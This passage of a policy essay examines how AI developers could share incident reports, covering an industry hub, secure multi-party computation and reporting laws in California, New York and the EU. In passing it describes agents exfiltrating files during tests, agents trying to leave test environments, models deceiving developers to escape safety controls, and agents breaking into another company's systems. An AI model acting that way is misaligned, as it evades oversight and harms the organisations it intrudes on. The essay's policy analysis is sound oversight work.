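Websites already depend on a similar system called Certificate Transparency. Organisations that issue websites' identity certificates submit them to public logs. Each log returns a signed, time-stamped promise to list the certificate, and major browsers refuse certificates without such promises. Because the certificates are public, outsiders can check whether a log listed them as promised. An AI hub can't publish unrepaired flaws, so its members have to trust the auditor.

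The scheme doesn't cover flaws that A's own staff discover, because no outsider submits a report and so nobody holds a receipt. The hub could require its testers to use machines that log every test automatically. The auditor would then see that B's agent sent files to an outside address in test 88 and that no notice followed. But an engineer who expects an awkward result can still run the test on another machine.

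All this costs money. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. It ranks trusted systems for sharing incidents and threats second among all priorities for importance, but sixth for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's researchers work for the evaluator Irregular, and the paper discloses that the firm could profit from several of the recommendations.

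### Adding numbers that nobody reveals

Sometimes members need only a total, such as how many times agents tried to leave their test environments last year. Secure multi-party computation lets them calculate the total without showing their own figures to A or to one another.

Suppose members A, B and C had 4, 7 and 2 incidents. Each splits its number into three random-looking parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two members. Their sums start again from 0 at 100, as a clock does at 12, so 104 becomes 4.

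| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum | Number that the parts encode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's incidents | 61 | 18 | 25 | 104 | 4 |
| B's incidents | 33 | 90 | 84 | 207 | 7 |
| C's incidents | 12 | 47 | 43 | 102 | 2 |
| Total of the parts held | 106, so 6 | 155, so 55 | 152, so 52 | 113 | 13 |

A sees only 33 from B and 12 from C, and can learn nothing about their figures from these numbers. Each member announces the total of the parts it holds: 6, 55 and 52. These add up to 113, or 13 if the count goes back to 0 at 100, which is the right answer.

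Employers in Boston have used the technique to measure pay gaps between men and women. Boston University researchers built software that split each employer's payroll figures between the university and the Boston Women's Workforce Council, so that neither could read them alone. The employers learned the overall gap without giving anyone their payroll figures in readable form.

The method has limits, especially in a small group. A can subtract its own 4 from 13 and learn that B and C had 9 incidents between them. If A and C share their numbers, they can work out B's exactly. The method also can't stop B from entering 1 when it had 7 incidents.

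More importantly for a hub, B's engineers can't learn what they need from a total, because they have to read the hidden sentence and understand what the agent did with it. A related technique can find exact matches between two private lists, so A and B could discover that they share a suspicious customer without revealing the rest of their customers. But it would miss the same trick in different words, because someone has to read a narrative report to see that it resembles another one.

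### Reports that go to the state

Members can also report directly to a public authority, so A can't intercept the report. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on advanced AI that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has its own rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk.

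| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents and possible remedies |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
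| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Warnings to other developers | Not among the listed recipients | Unclear | No express duty |

The European code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It sets reporting deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

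New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The source for the Act's 24-hour rule is an encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline may be less strict than it looks. CDO Magazine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act, Setting Nation-Leading Rules for Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written before the final amendments, says the 72 hours start when the developer confirms that an incident occurred. If the office still counts this way, a developer could spend three weeks confirming an incident and still report on time.

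None of these laws would have made A warn B. California's law, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a developer to report incidents involving its own frontier models, so A has no duty to report a weakness in B's. The researcher could report it, since the state also accepts reports from the public, but leaked office files would probably not count as a reportable incident. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists incidents such as loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape safety controls.

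Even a report that qualified might not reach anyone who could use it. California may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list doesn't include other developers. The state must consider trade secrets and security first, and the reports are exempt from the public records law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a New York report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. California asks for the same four things, which wouldn't be enough for B's engineers to reproduce an attack.

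The fine is also small for a large developer. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and its definition of a large developer starts at $500 million in yearly revenue, so a fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. In the forwarding model, a $1 million fine would raise the cost of being caught from $100 million to $101 million.

The state could help more if the law required it to warn developers whose models are likely to share a problem, and to give them enough detail to test for it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks it is too narrow and that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier, broader bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). On 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including continuing oversight of developers and ways to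 respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### The Paris commitments

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, gives six states and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

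The signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, losses of control and early signs of serious harm, including between AI companies. But they agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. A could make the same commitment without reading the researcher's report.

They went further on evaluations, agreeing to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold test methods, risk assessments and stress-test results. With a standard format, A would find it harder to make its own agent look good by choosing convenient attacks. If every entry has to give the number of email and spreadsheet attacks, readers can see that A used 900 of one and 100 of the other.

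However, the declaration doesn't define "non-sensitive", so each signatory will presumably decide for itself. Readers also wouldn't know about tests that a company ran and never published. Medical researchers deal with this by registering a trial before they know its results. AI companies could register evaluations the same way, and everyone could then see which entries had no results.

Governments also promised secure and confidential channels for employees and others who report systemic risks, and this commitment may matter more to B. An engineer at A who knows that the hub held back a warning could use one of these channels, which would make discovery more likely even for flaws that A's own staff found. But she would need reasonable grounds to think that the risk was systemic, and a leak by one office agent might not qualify.

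The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties. It is too early to say that the commitments have failed, but so far they don't oblige an operator to forward anything.

### Whether strict rules reduce reporting

These rules may lead companies to report less. A company won't volunteer a near miss if the hub will publish it a month later and a customer's lawyer will read it. Pilots' distrust of the FAA's reporting scheme shows that the concern is serious.

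Fewer reports can still mean more warnings. Suppose the members know of 100 flaws. Under loose rules they report 80 and A forwards half, so 40 warnings arrive. Under strict rules they report only 50 but A forwards 95%, so 47 or 48 arrive. The strict rules do worse only if reports fall below about 42. These numbers are invented, and the missing reports could be the most important ones. But a fall in reporting doesn't by itself show that a rule has failed.

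The objection also depends on whose flaw is reported. The researcher who finds the hidden sentence wants B to know about it, so rapid private forwarding gives her no reason to stay silent and may encourage her to report. Longpre and colleagues think researchers may hesitate to use channels that don't explain what happens after a report. But when B reports its own near miss, it could lose customers if the report is published. A hub can forward outsiders' reports at once and still give members' reports about themselves more protection by publishing only the lessons, after a delay.

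Compulsory reporting makes it risky for a company to refuse openly, but the company can still avoid discovering incidents. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly will have less to report. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported that OpenAI asked in August 2026 for the law to be stronger on this point. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI vuole maggiori controlli sui modelli AI*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past other organisations' security and expose their confidential information. OpenAI had a reputation to repair, since it had opposed the broader California bill in 2024 and its agents had just broken into Hugging Face. The proposal is still sensible, because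 a reporting requirement does little if developers don't also have to look for incidents.

From 1 January 2027, California must produce a yearly summary of incidents with names removed. A very short list could mean that little went wrong, that the definition of an incident was too narrow, or that developers weren't looking. Because there are only a handful of large developers, the state may also have to leave out so much detail that nobody can tell which explanation is right.
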